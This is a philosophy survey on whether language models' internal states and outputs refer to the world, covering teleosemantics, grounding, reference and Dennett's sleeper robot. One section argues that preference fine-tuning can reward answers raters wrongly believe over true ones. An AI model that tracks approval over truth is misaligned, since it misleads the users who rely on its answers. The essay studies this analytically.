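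People often write about things that are absent or invented. Williams raises this as a serious hurdle for the idea that a model's states could carry information about things by correlating with words. "Uranium" appears in many thrillers written nowhere near any uranium, so a state that responds to the word is poor evidence that uranium is present. The state could still carry information about what uranium is *like*. Texts mostly give the half-life as 4.5 billion years because physicists measured it, and if it had been a thousand years, they would mostly have given a different figure. As with any long chain, how much of this information survives depends on how well people correct errors along the way.

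A more serious weakness in the comparison with people is that a chemistry student who reads about uranium has already handled other metals and felt the weight of heavy things, while a language model has had no such contact with the world. Any one word in a dictionary can be learned from the others, but it doesn't follow that all of them can be learned that way. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models differ substantially from living things because they depend entirely on other people's contact with the world. They can reply that their two conditions apply to each state separately, and that the contact can be other people's. Anyone who thinks, like Harnad, that a system must build its indirect representations from its own direct ones will reject this reply.

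### Rewarded for truth or for agreement?

The fourth step is the most disputed. To improve accuracy, a developer might have people compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one. Direct preference optimisation is a common way to use their choices. Let *p*(*A*) and *p*(*B*) be the model's current probabilities of giving the preferred answer *A* and the rejected answer *B*, and let *q*(*A*) and *q*(*B*) be the probabilities before this training. For each pair, the method adjusts the model to reduce

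−ln[1/(1 + e^(−*βh*))], where *h* = ln(*p*(*A*)/*q*(*A*)) − ln(*p*(*B*)/*q*(*B*)).

The constant *β* affects how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. If *β* is 1, the quantity starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of *A* and halves that of *B*.

The formula refers only to which answer the raters preferred, not to uranium. Suppose they compare "pure uranium is a silvery metal that does not glow" with "pure uranium glows green". The first is true, but many people know uranium mainly from cartoons, so the raters might choose the second. If they do, training will make the false answer more likely in the same way it would have made the true one more likely.

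Suppose the raters make 1,000 comparisons about uranium and are right in 950. A state that always led the model to the true answer would match 950 of their choices, while one that led it to whatever the raters believed would match all 1,000. If the two states competed, training would favour the one that tracked the raters' beliefs.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. Williams disagrees, arguing that fine-tuning rejects false answers *because* they are false. But his own example, in which Poland's capital moves without most people hearing about it, is a problem for this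 view. If the raters haven't heard either, they will go on approving of "Warsaw".

Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the raters are usually right, and that the facts about uranium help explain why. A rater prefers the correct half-life because she read it in a book, whose figure goes back to somebody's measurements. The facts therefore contributed to the selection indirectly, through the raters' beliefs.

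This reply leaves open the familiar problem of whether a state represents its near cause or its far one. Millikan could say that the frog's signal is about food rather than an image on the retina, because frogs can't live on retinal images. But training can preserve a model's states just because they win approval, since a false answer that raters like earns the full reward. Where only raters' opinions shaped a state, Millikan's method of assigning content favours the ICML paper's conclusion.

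Even on that conclusion, uranium may still be part of what the state represents. A state that represents that *people believe uranium is silvery* is partly about uranium, just as an opinion poll about a politician is partly about the politician. But the state is correct if people have that belief, whether or not uranium is silvery. To exclude uranium altogether, a critic has to hold that the state represents only that people will approve of certain *words*. Ruyant takes a related position in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, arguing that a language model as a whole represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers construct, and doesn't represent the world directly.

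Fine-tuning also need not always favour what raters believe over what is true. Developers can ask raters to check reliable sources, which ties approval more closely to fact. For some tasks they can leave opinion out, for example by running the model's code to see whether it works, though most claims about uranium can't be checked automatically like this. They may also replace a model after users discover expensive mistakes, including mistakes that the raters shared.

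### Borrowed selection

Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that better ratings wouldn't solve the problem. A frog goes hungry when its own detector fails, whereas in fine-tuning the rater is in contact with the world and the model gets only her verdict on some text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world derives from the rater's, and that teleosemantics worked for frogs because they were already in contact with what their states were about.

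A sniffer dog's handler trains it by hiding explosives and giving it a treat for finding them. The explosives themselves don't benefit the dog, and the handler judges its success by knowing where they are. Most people would still say that the training gave the dog a state about explosives, or at least about their smell. A state can therefore have content even when the standard of success comes from someone else. The dog does differ from the model in that it can smell the explosives.

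Cojocariu also makes a separate argument about contact. If the fly disappears, the frog's signal stops, whereas a language model's states vary with text. He imagines settlers taking a model to Mars. Their use of "outside" changes quickly, because going outside without a suit is fatal, but the model may still suggest stepping outside for some fresh air. The model, which Cojocariu compares to "a map of Earth carried to Mars", won't adjust until it receives text that reflects life on Mars.

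The Mars comparison shows that a text-trained model can be badly out of date, but not that it has no content, as he wants to conclude. A map of Earth is no help in finding a crater on Mars, but it is still a map of Earth. Smith made a similar point about a traffic simulation that is still about Bangalore inside a lead vault. If all the uranium in the world vanished tonight, a chemist's beliefs about it would also be unchanged until she heard the news.

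These arguments rest on Cojocariu's own theory of reference. He thinks a child must first encounter dogs, then use the word "dog" for the dogs encountered, and only then use it in general statements such as "dogs are mammals". In his view, reference comes from coordinating these two uses of the word, and a language model has only the second. Anyone who accepts this order will deny that training on text could be enough for reference, whatever the raters do.

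### Late training and lucky copies

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning could determine whether a model's states have content, because prediction training produces most of the model's abilities and fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure" added afterwards. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate matters, since a simple animal can have states with content and a system without them might produce impressive text.

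That answers the worry about ability well, but it doesn't show how much of the model is affected by fine-tuning. Perhaps none of the comparisons mentioned uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects where fine-tuning emphasised accuracy. They could extend the claim with Millikan's idea of derived functions. If fine-tuning favoured a general mechanism for retrieving facts, a particular state might inherit its function from that mechanism, as an octopus's new skin pattern does from the system that produces it. This works only if the model has such a mechanism and doesn't store facts about each subject in a different way.

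They also argue, more cautiously, that prediction training alone sometimes selects for information about the world. There are many more ways to state facts than there are facts. If 200 countries each have a capital and people have 1,000 ways of naming it in a sentence, a model could store 200,000 sentences, or it could use much less storage by keeping 200 pairs and 1,000 patterns. But it would save just as much if the pairs recorded what people usually write rather than which city is the capital, so we can't tell from efficiency which of these the model's states represent. The argument is most convincing for restricted domains such as Othello.

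Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory depends on history, so they face a version of Swampman. If an untrained model's random starting numbers happened to match those of a finished chatbot exactly, it would give the same answers about uranium. But they hold that its states would be about nothing until further training gave them functions. If a model went through prediction training only and ended up, by luck, with the numbers of a fine-tuned one, it would have only whatever content prediction training can supply. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different because the original's training explains the copy's numbers.

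### Matching the structure of the world

A structural theory starts from relations among a model's states rather than the information in single states. Williams discusses several studies that found that such relations match something outside the model. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues gave three language models the names of colours. Names of similar colours tended to produce similar activity, so the pattern modestly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. As with capital cities, the match could be a side effect of patterns in text, such as the related ways people use "turquoise" and "navy".

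Williams follows Shea in counting only matches that the model uses. Merullo and colleagues found some evidence in 2024 that a model's later processing responds to such relations. They identified a change in activity that took a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw", then added the same change while the model was processing other countries. "China" then led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", although the change had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

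In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested whether such a match contributes to a model's success. They shifted a model's activity for a city away from the values that corresponded to the city's real latitude and longitude. The model became much worse at naming the city's country. Shifting the activity towards the right values helped only slightly. Williams has two reservations about taking this as proof that the model represents geography. The model had learned only to predict text, so he thinks the researchers should have measured whether its answers became less *probable* in human text, rather than less correct. They also didn't test the rival explanation that the model was relying on patterns among place names.

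Uranium would be a difficult case for this kind of test. A model might place it between protactinium and neptunium, the elements with one proton fewer and one more. But textbooks list the elements in that order too, so the test couldn't distinguish a match with the elements from a match with the textbooks.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein survey informational, causal, structural and teleological theories of representation and argue that language models meet important conditions of each. They also reject the argument that a model can't represent the world because its training rewarded only the prediction of words. That argument looks weak, since natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet animals evolved internal states that represent food and predators. Goldstein and Levinstein are more tentative about whether models have beliefs and desires.

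Agreement among so many theories is encouraging, but they may still disagree about what the states represent. The same state might be about uranium according to an informational theory that allows long chains, but about people's opinions according to a teleological theory based on what earned the reward.

### Does the word on the screen refer?

A chatbot's output needs separate treatment because words, unlike brain states, already belong to a public language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* that this is not enough to give the output meaning. An expression can often stand for several things, and in their view only the speaker's intentions and other attitudes determine which. A person who says "Mercury is dangerous" means either the metal or the planet, but they argue that a language model lacks the attitudes that would determine which one the word refers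 to. They extend the argument from ambiguous words to all words, since any expression has many possible interpretations.

They base their claim about models partly on the grounding problem, saying that models that learn from text alone have no information about the things words stand for. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about internal states, this argument supports the claim much less, and a state that represents the metal could partly substitute for an intention to talk about the metal. It wouldn't be a full substitute, because representing something is not the same as intending to refer to it.

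Grindrod argues that a chatbot's sentences can have meaning even if the model's states fail the conditions for mental content, because linguistic meaning depends on a language that already exists. In Gareth Evans's theory of names, which Grindrod uses, some people are acquainted with the bearer of a name and keep the practice of using it going, while others only take part in that practice. A chatbot could belong to the second group. Grindrod also applies Millikan's theory, on which people have kept reproducing the word "uranium" because it helps speakers and hearers deal with uranium. On this theory, a new copy of the word has the same function, whatever produced it.

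This view explains the railway announcement well, and it explains why a reader can learn the half-life of uranium from a chatbot without having any opinion about how it works inside. But it lets text have meaning on quite weak conditions. A program that picked English words at random might occasionally print "uranium is a metal", and many people would hesitate to call that a statement about uranium. A defender can reply that the string is an English sentence with its usual meaning, although nobody has used it to say anything.

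Kripke's account of names suggests a more specific link. Martin Klaproth announced the discovery of uranium in 1789 and named it after the planet Uranus. What he took for the pure metal was an oxide, and nobody isolated the metal until 1841, but the word passed from chemist to chemist and eventually into the text on which developers train models. But Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch (2025) answers that a model's design can replace that intention, because developers build the model to continue the patterns in its training text, which keeps its use of a word in line with earlier use. Koch applies the argument to proper names and words for natural kinds, so it covers "uranium". Pepp (2025) drops the requirement, arguing that people can pass on reference by mechanical repetition.

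Another reply attributes the intention to the designers. They want the model to use English words as English speakers do, and this general intention covers words they have never thought about, just as a printer can intend to reproduce a book without having read it. The output's meaning would be derived from the designers' intentions, as a road sign's meaning is derived from the intentions of the people who put it up. This is a natural view of a chatbot as a tool, and it does not depend on the model's internal states.

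The designers' intentions are less helpful when a model introduces a name of its own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give the example of a model that draws a picture out of typed characters and names one of its parts. No earlier speaker used the name for that part, and no designer had that part in mind. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has intentions if the best explanation of its behaviour attributes intentions to it. Pepp prefers to appeal to a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind. "Uranium" doesn't raise this problem, because people had been using the word for more than two centuries.

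Some philosophers would explain meaning without reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that models can learn such roles from text. For example, "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that systematic relations among a model's states don't amount to meaning, because they reflect patterns in what people say about the world, not patterns in the world.

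A variation on Putnam's Twin Earth separates these views. Suppose people on a distant planet have written the same texts as we have, but the metal they call "uranium" is a different substance that has passed all the same tests so far. Engineers there train a model identical to ours. If a word's role fixes what it is about, both models' words are about the same thing. If reference comes through chains of speakers, our model's word refers to uranium and theirs to the other metal. Examining the models would not reveal this difference, but neither would examining two schoolchildren who had learned the word from those texts.

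### What more evidence could settle

Some of these disputes depend on how developers train models. We could find out how often raters check sources, how many rewards come from automatic tests, and whether fine-tuning changes the states involved in answers about uranium. Researchers can also look for states that track whether a claim is true rather than whether it is popular, though the results so far are a reason for caution. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) in which probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had probably learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found in Wikipedia. A better test would use subjects on which most people are wrong, such as whether uranium glows, and alter the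 model's state to see which answers change.

Other disputes would continue even if the developers published every detail of training, because those details matter only under a theory that gives them a role. Training details can't show whether contact through other people is enough for reference, whether a lucky copy has content, or whether a sentence needs a speaker's intention to have meaning. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that if reference requires the kind of involvement with the world that people have, language models plainly don't refer.

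Even if a theory implies that a language model's states have content, that content may differ from the content of human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may divide the world in ways that match no human concept, because its training differs so much from a human life. One state might group uranium with other things that matter in the same way for prediction or reward. The word "uranium" on the screen could then refer to uranium, because it is an English word, while the state that produced it represented something English has no word for.

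## A robot built to protect a sleeper: purposes, stakes and consciousness

Developers train a chatbot to serve their own purposes, so any meaning in its states may seem borrowed from them. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argues that the meaning of human thoughts is borrowed in the same way. His main example is a machine that has to look after its unconscious owner.

### The sleeper and the genes

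Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Your children will be dead long before then, and later descendants may not care about you, so the capsule needs its own protection and power. You could fix it to a well-supplied site, like a plant, but then it couldn't escape if someone built a motorway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can move around like an animal.

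Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, anticipate danger and decide when to cooperate with other sleepers' robots, which compete with it for supplies. It also has to monitor its own states, and it can report on them. Some of its projects may take a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you.

Many philosophers would say that the robot's states are about floods and fuel only in a borrowed sense, because you built it for your own ends. Dennett's argument applies the same reasoning to people:

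1. If a system exists to serve something else's interests, its intentionality is derived, however cleverly it plans.
2. Natural selection built human beings as what Richard Dawkins calls "survival machines" for their genes.
3. So human intentionality is derived too.

Dennett accepts the conclusion. He calls the genes the "Unmeant Meaners", but he doesn't believe that genes think. In his view natural selection represents nothing either, so the regress of interpreters ends with a process that has no thoughts to explain.

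### A vending machine moves to Panama

Dennett supports the argument with a simpler machine, a drinks dispenser built to accept American quarters. Some worthless metal discs put it into the same state as a real quarter does. Accepting a disc is a mistake only because the designers and owners wanted the machine to detect quarters, not because of the laws of physics.

Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same size, weight and metal as American quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the same internal state now counts as correct when a quarter-balboa causes it and mistaken when a quarter does. Dennett thinks the machine's first acceptance of a quarter-balboa is correct if a Panamanian drinks company chose the machine to detect those coins, but means nothing if the machine arrived by accident.

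Few people mind saying this about a vending machine, but Dennett also says it about people and accepts two consequences. One is that thinkers lose their special authority over what their own thoughts mean, since a change of surroundings and function could change the meaning without their noticing. The other is that there may be no fact about what a thought means. He imagines a tribe that has only ever applied the word "glug" to methane, the explosive gas in its marshes. When visitors show them acetylene, a related gas, they call that "glug" too. If nothing in their history or habits settles whether "glug" means methane or a wider kind that includes both gases, Dennett holds that there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake.

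Putnam and Burge had already questioned whether thinkers always know what their words mean, so the second consequence is the distinctive one. It would also mean that the dispute about the frog has no right answer, if "food" and "small dark thing" fit the frog's history equally well. But a philosopher can agree that selection gives thoughts their content and still reject this consequence by arguing, as Millikan does, that the history is more specific than Dennett allows.

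### Borrowed from whom?

John Searle defends original intentionality. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* explains that, for Searle, the meaning of language derives from the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain. On this view, a written shopping list needs a reader to give it meaning, but a shopper's thought of milk does not. Dennett answers that the items on a list in the head get their meaning the same way as those on paper, from the list's role in some larger set of purposes.

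Dretske took a middle position. He told Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was first made but could acquire it by learning. The sleeper's robot would then start with borrowed content and gain its own over its first years of service. Dennett replies that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give a state its own content, evolution can do the same for an inborn state. This is a good reply to Dretske, but it seems to make evolution a source of original content, which is hard to square with Dennett's view that humans have none.

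Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, attacks the comparison between selection and design. If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain why this corkscrew has that function. Selection acted on the hearts of my ancestors, so it can give my heart a function only if my heart belongs to the same type as theirs. Nanay argues that Dennett has no acceptable way to define the type:

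- Defining hearts by their function is circular, because the function is what we are trying to explain.
- Defining them by shape fails because a fish's heart differs from a crocodile's, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Defining them by descent puts an eagle's wing in the same type as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, Nanay says, because how recent they must be depends on when the function changed.

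If this argument works, it threatens teleosemantics as a whole, since Millikan and Neander also derive a trait's function from its ancestors. They could reply that we can describe how selection has recently acted on a line of forelimbs before we call any of them wings. Nanay adds that the argument shows only that Dennett's quick argument for computers being our equals fails, and leaves open whether computers can think.

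The word "derived" raises a simpler difficulty. Van Moer (2006) complains that many philosophers confuse original intentionality with intrinsic intentionality. An intrinsic property doesn't depend on anything outside its bearer, so if history helps to fix what thoughts are about, their content is not intrinsic. It can still be original, because natural selection has no interpretations or purposes from which that content could derive. Even though farmers bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, a sheepdog's perception of a sheep doesn't depend on a farmer's interpretation.

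Dennett is therefore right that serving someone else's ends doesn't make a robot's states fundamentally unlike ours, but this is a reason to think the robot has original content too, not that we lack it. People who still feel that the robot lacks something usually say it needs a body properly engaged with the world, something at stake for itself, or consciousness.

### Training a robot to act

The sleeper's robot has a body, and engineers now control robots with the kind of network that runs a chatbot. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on text and images, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, often while a person steers them. This training brings the movement the network predicts at each moment closer to the recorded one. RT-2, a Google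 DeepMind model from 2023, treats movements as words. It divides the range of each quantity, such as how far the gripper moves to the left, into 256 steps and predicts a step number. If the gripper's range were 10 centimetres, each step would be about 0.4 millimetres. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention more recent examples, Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are also trained on the position of the robot's joints and descriptions of the overall task.

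Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. They think models trained on text can do it without one. To show that a body isn't enough, they describe SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a request into simple steps and separate software moves the robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so its states represent no more than they did before. They argue that adding images isn't enough either. A model called CLIP was trained only to match images with their captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gave its states the function of tracking anything beyond images and words.

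They think models like Gemini Robotics are different because training links perception, action and success. Some of the model's internal states survive training because they help it choose movements that bring about a result in the world. This adds a standard of correctness to any the model inherited from text.

How far this holds depends on what the training measures. Suppose two predicted movements each differ from the recorded one by a centimetre, but one grasps the cup and the other knocks it over. Training that only imitates the recording penalises them about equally. The cup affects this training only indirectly, because developers tend to keep recordings in which the person succeeded, much as facts about uranium affect a chatbot through its raters. If developers also let the robot try the task and reward it when the cup ends up in the sink, the cup's position directly affects which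 states training preserves. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is strongest for this second kind of training.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, objected that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as oven thermostats, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller has very simple contents, or they could require more, such as Haugeland's general scheme of stand-ins. They say that content requires neither understanding nor consciousness. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, can represent edges without knowing anything about them.

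On their theory, then, bodily engagement can give states content but isn't required for it. Harnad would disagree, since he thinks symbols must ultimately connect with a system's own senses. Researchers could test whether a robot uses an internal state as a record of the cup's position by altering that state, as others did with the Othello network, and watching where the gripper goes. This wouldn't settle whether a text-trained model has content, because the dispute with Harnad is about which histories can give states content.

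### Which part of an agent does the representing?

Many AI systems now combine a language model with stored notes, search and other tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that lasts for hours. They suggest that different components may get their content in different ways.

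Suppose an agent saves the note "flight leaves at 9:40" and reads it the next day to order a taxi. The flight is recorded in the note, not in the model's permanent connections, and the note already has a public meaning as an English sentence. When the model reads the note, its temporary activity may also represent the flight, because training shaped how the model handles such sentences. If someone changes the note to 8:40 and the taxi comes an hour earlier, the note is guiding the agent's behaviour. If the agent instead checks the airline's website and corrects the note, we need to include the website and the checking to explain how the agent keeps track of the flight. So what represents the flight may depend on which behaviour we want to explain.

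### Caring about being right

Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that machines lack judgment, which neither a camera nor an arm would supply. Judgment is deliberate thought that is fair-minded, suited to the situation, and grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith distinguishes it from reckoning, which *Reckoning and Judgment* describes as the calculative rationality at which computers excel. Reckoning covers the work of both older programs that followed hand-written rules and newer ones that learn from data.

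Brian Cantwell Smith thinks that a system with judgment treats its representations as answerable to the world. For example, a driver who reaches a river and finds that the bridge on her map is gone decides that the map is wrong, because she was using it to deal with the river. In passages quoted by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, he says that a system must distinguish appearance from reality, "must care about the difference" and must take itself to be a knower. Most computer systems, he writes, "don't give a damn", although they represent the world in ways that matter to us.

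According to that remark, computers do represent the world. Smith makes caring a condition for judgment and for registering an object *as* an object, both of which take more than representation. He requires even the super-sunflower's tracking to matter to the plant, but only in the sense that the plant does better when it faces the sun. The sleeper's robot might meet that weaker condition, since it breaks down if it runs out of fuel. Smith would still ask whether the robot cares where the fuel is or only responds to signals that have led to fuel before.

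The phrase about not giving a damn comes from Haugeland, who made the same complaint about computers in 1979. He later explained the missing attitude as commitment. Suppose a chess player notices that both her bishops are on white squares, although she has promoted no pawns. This can't happen in a legal game, so she has to find out who made an illegal move or admit that the game has stopped being chess. Haugeland thought that only someone prepared to insist on such standards can take a piece of wood to be a bishop. Scientists have a similar commitment. When Mercury's orbit didn't match the predictions of Newton's law, astronomers could not ignore the mismatch. They first searched for an unseen planet, Vulcan, and eventually gave up Newton's law.

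Haugeland's account of stand-ins does not require commitment. An ant's home vector can stand in for its nest even if the ant is committed to nothing. His accounts of stand-ins and commitment fit together if commitment is what turns a stand-in into a thought about an object that could prove the thinker wrong.

Mitchell thinks Smith's verdict on AI remains true in 2026. In her view, chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake, and they learn from human writing, which already divides the world into objects. She also says they lack the kind of "world model" that lets people cope with new situations. The Othello and taxi networks are evidence against the broader claim that AI has no world models, since both appear to contain a usable model of a small, closed world. But Mitchell is concerned with what lies outside a system's training, and those experiments provide much less evidence about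 that.

It is hard to say what evidence would count against Smith. Mitchell classes gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and predictions of protein structure as reckoning, so more achievements like these wouldn't count against him. A more relevant test is whether a system looks for its own mistakes unprompted, even when admitting them means losing a reward. But developers could train a model to do that too, and Smith could call the result more reckoning. Unless he can say what caring consists of, apart from such behaviour, no test of behaviour can show whether he is right.

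### Errors the system can detect

The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard holds that a state represents something *for the system* only if the system can detect, at least sometimes, that the state is wrong. This condition is easier to test, and he applies it to representation in general. He complains that in theories like Millikan's, only an outside observer can discover an error. We find out that the frog's signal is false by comparing what frogs needed in the past with what is in front of this frog now. The frog can't make that comparison, so it can't learn from the error.

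His solution is to treat representations as anticipations of how an interaction will go. The frog's state indicates that flicking its tongue will lead to eating. If its mouth stays empty, the anticipation has failed, and the frog can respond to the failure. A displaced desert ant does something similar when it reaches the end of its run, finds no nest and begins to search.

The condition can't require the ability to detect every error, since a historian's belief about a Pharaoh's breakfast may be false even if all the evidence has perished. Error detection also isn't enough to make representation matter to a system. Smith's 6-bit check code lets a computer detect that a stored word has changed, but the computer loses nothing if the word is wrong. Bickhard therefore links representation to systems that must keep acting to continue existing, such as a bacterium that swims towards sugar. This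 makes stakes relevant again, but only in the sense that a sunflower has something at stake.

Researchers can test whether a system detects its own errors by making one of its actions fail. A robot that misses a cup, registers that its gripper is empty and tries again meets this part of Bickhard's condition. A language model that only writes text gets no such feedback from the world while in use. During training, a separate program measures its errors and adjusts it. But if the model can run the code it writes, it can use error messages to detect failures and revise the code.

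### Consciousness as the source of aboutness

Philosophers who believe in phenomenal intentionality think all original intentionality comes from phenomenal character, which is what an experience is like for the person who has it. They think all of these proposals are mistaken about the source of intentionality. In their view, causal links, selection and success in action are ways of tracking things, and no amount of tracking can make a state about anything unless consciousness is involved somewhere.

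Angela Mendelovici has argued that tracking gives experiences the wrong contents. A ripe tomato looks as if a simple, uniform redness covers its skin, but the visual system tracks a complicated tendency of the skin to reflect some wavelengths of light more than others. If tracking determined content, the experience would represent that tendency, yet nothing about the experience suggests wavelengths. A defender of tracking can reply that an experience may represent a property without revealing its nature, just as people referred to H₂O before they knew any chemistry.

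Another argument starts from how definite our thoughts seem. Tracking relations don't easily distinguish a cow from its undetached parts, yet someone looking at a cow seems to be thinking of the cow, not its parts. Terence Horgan and others conclude that conscious experience must supply the difference. Their argument depends on people being able to tell by introspection what they mean, and Dennett denies that we have this authority. It will therefore seem strong to readers who find his view of "glug" incredible, but not to those who accept it.

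Theories of phenomenal intentionality also have difficulty explaining thoughts about absent things. Le Verrier and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same experiences while thinking about different planets. To explain the difference, a phenomenal theorist has to appeal to something outside experience, such as the causal history of the name "Uranus". Consciousness might explain why it seems to Le Verrier that there is a planet, but it can't by itself determine which planet he is thinking about.

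The theory also has to account for unconscious states, which include most of what a person believes at any moment. Searle answered that an unconscious state is about something only if it could in principle become conscious. *Searle and the "Deep Unconscious"* replies with Millikan's theory of functions, which defines intentionality without mentioning consciousness. If Searle is right and ants are not conscious, an ant's home vector is not about anything, no matter how precisely its errors predict where the ant will search, and biologists would still need some word for what the vector does.

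Part of the dispute is therefore whether consciousness is required for all representation or only for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that Searle's original 1980 argument doesn't directly support his later emphasis on consciousness. Someone who rejects the link between consciousness and understanding could hold that a program might understand without being conscious, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

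Blindsight provides some evidence that an unconscious state can represent a location and can be wrong about it. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but some can still point to a light there much more accurately than chance. A phenomenal theorist can answer that the state guiding their pointing only tracks the light, or that the patients have a faint experience they don't report.

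The evidence is weaker for machines, because a chatbot that describes its experiences has learned from many human descriptions of experience. The same would be true of the sleeper's robot if it had learned to talk from human text. If the robot was never conscious, a strict phenomenal theorist must say that none of its own states was ever about a flood, even though it avoided floods for four centuries.
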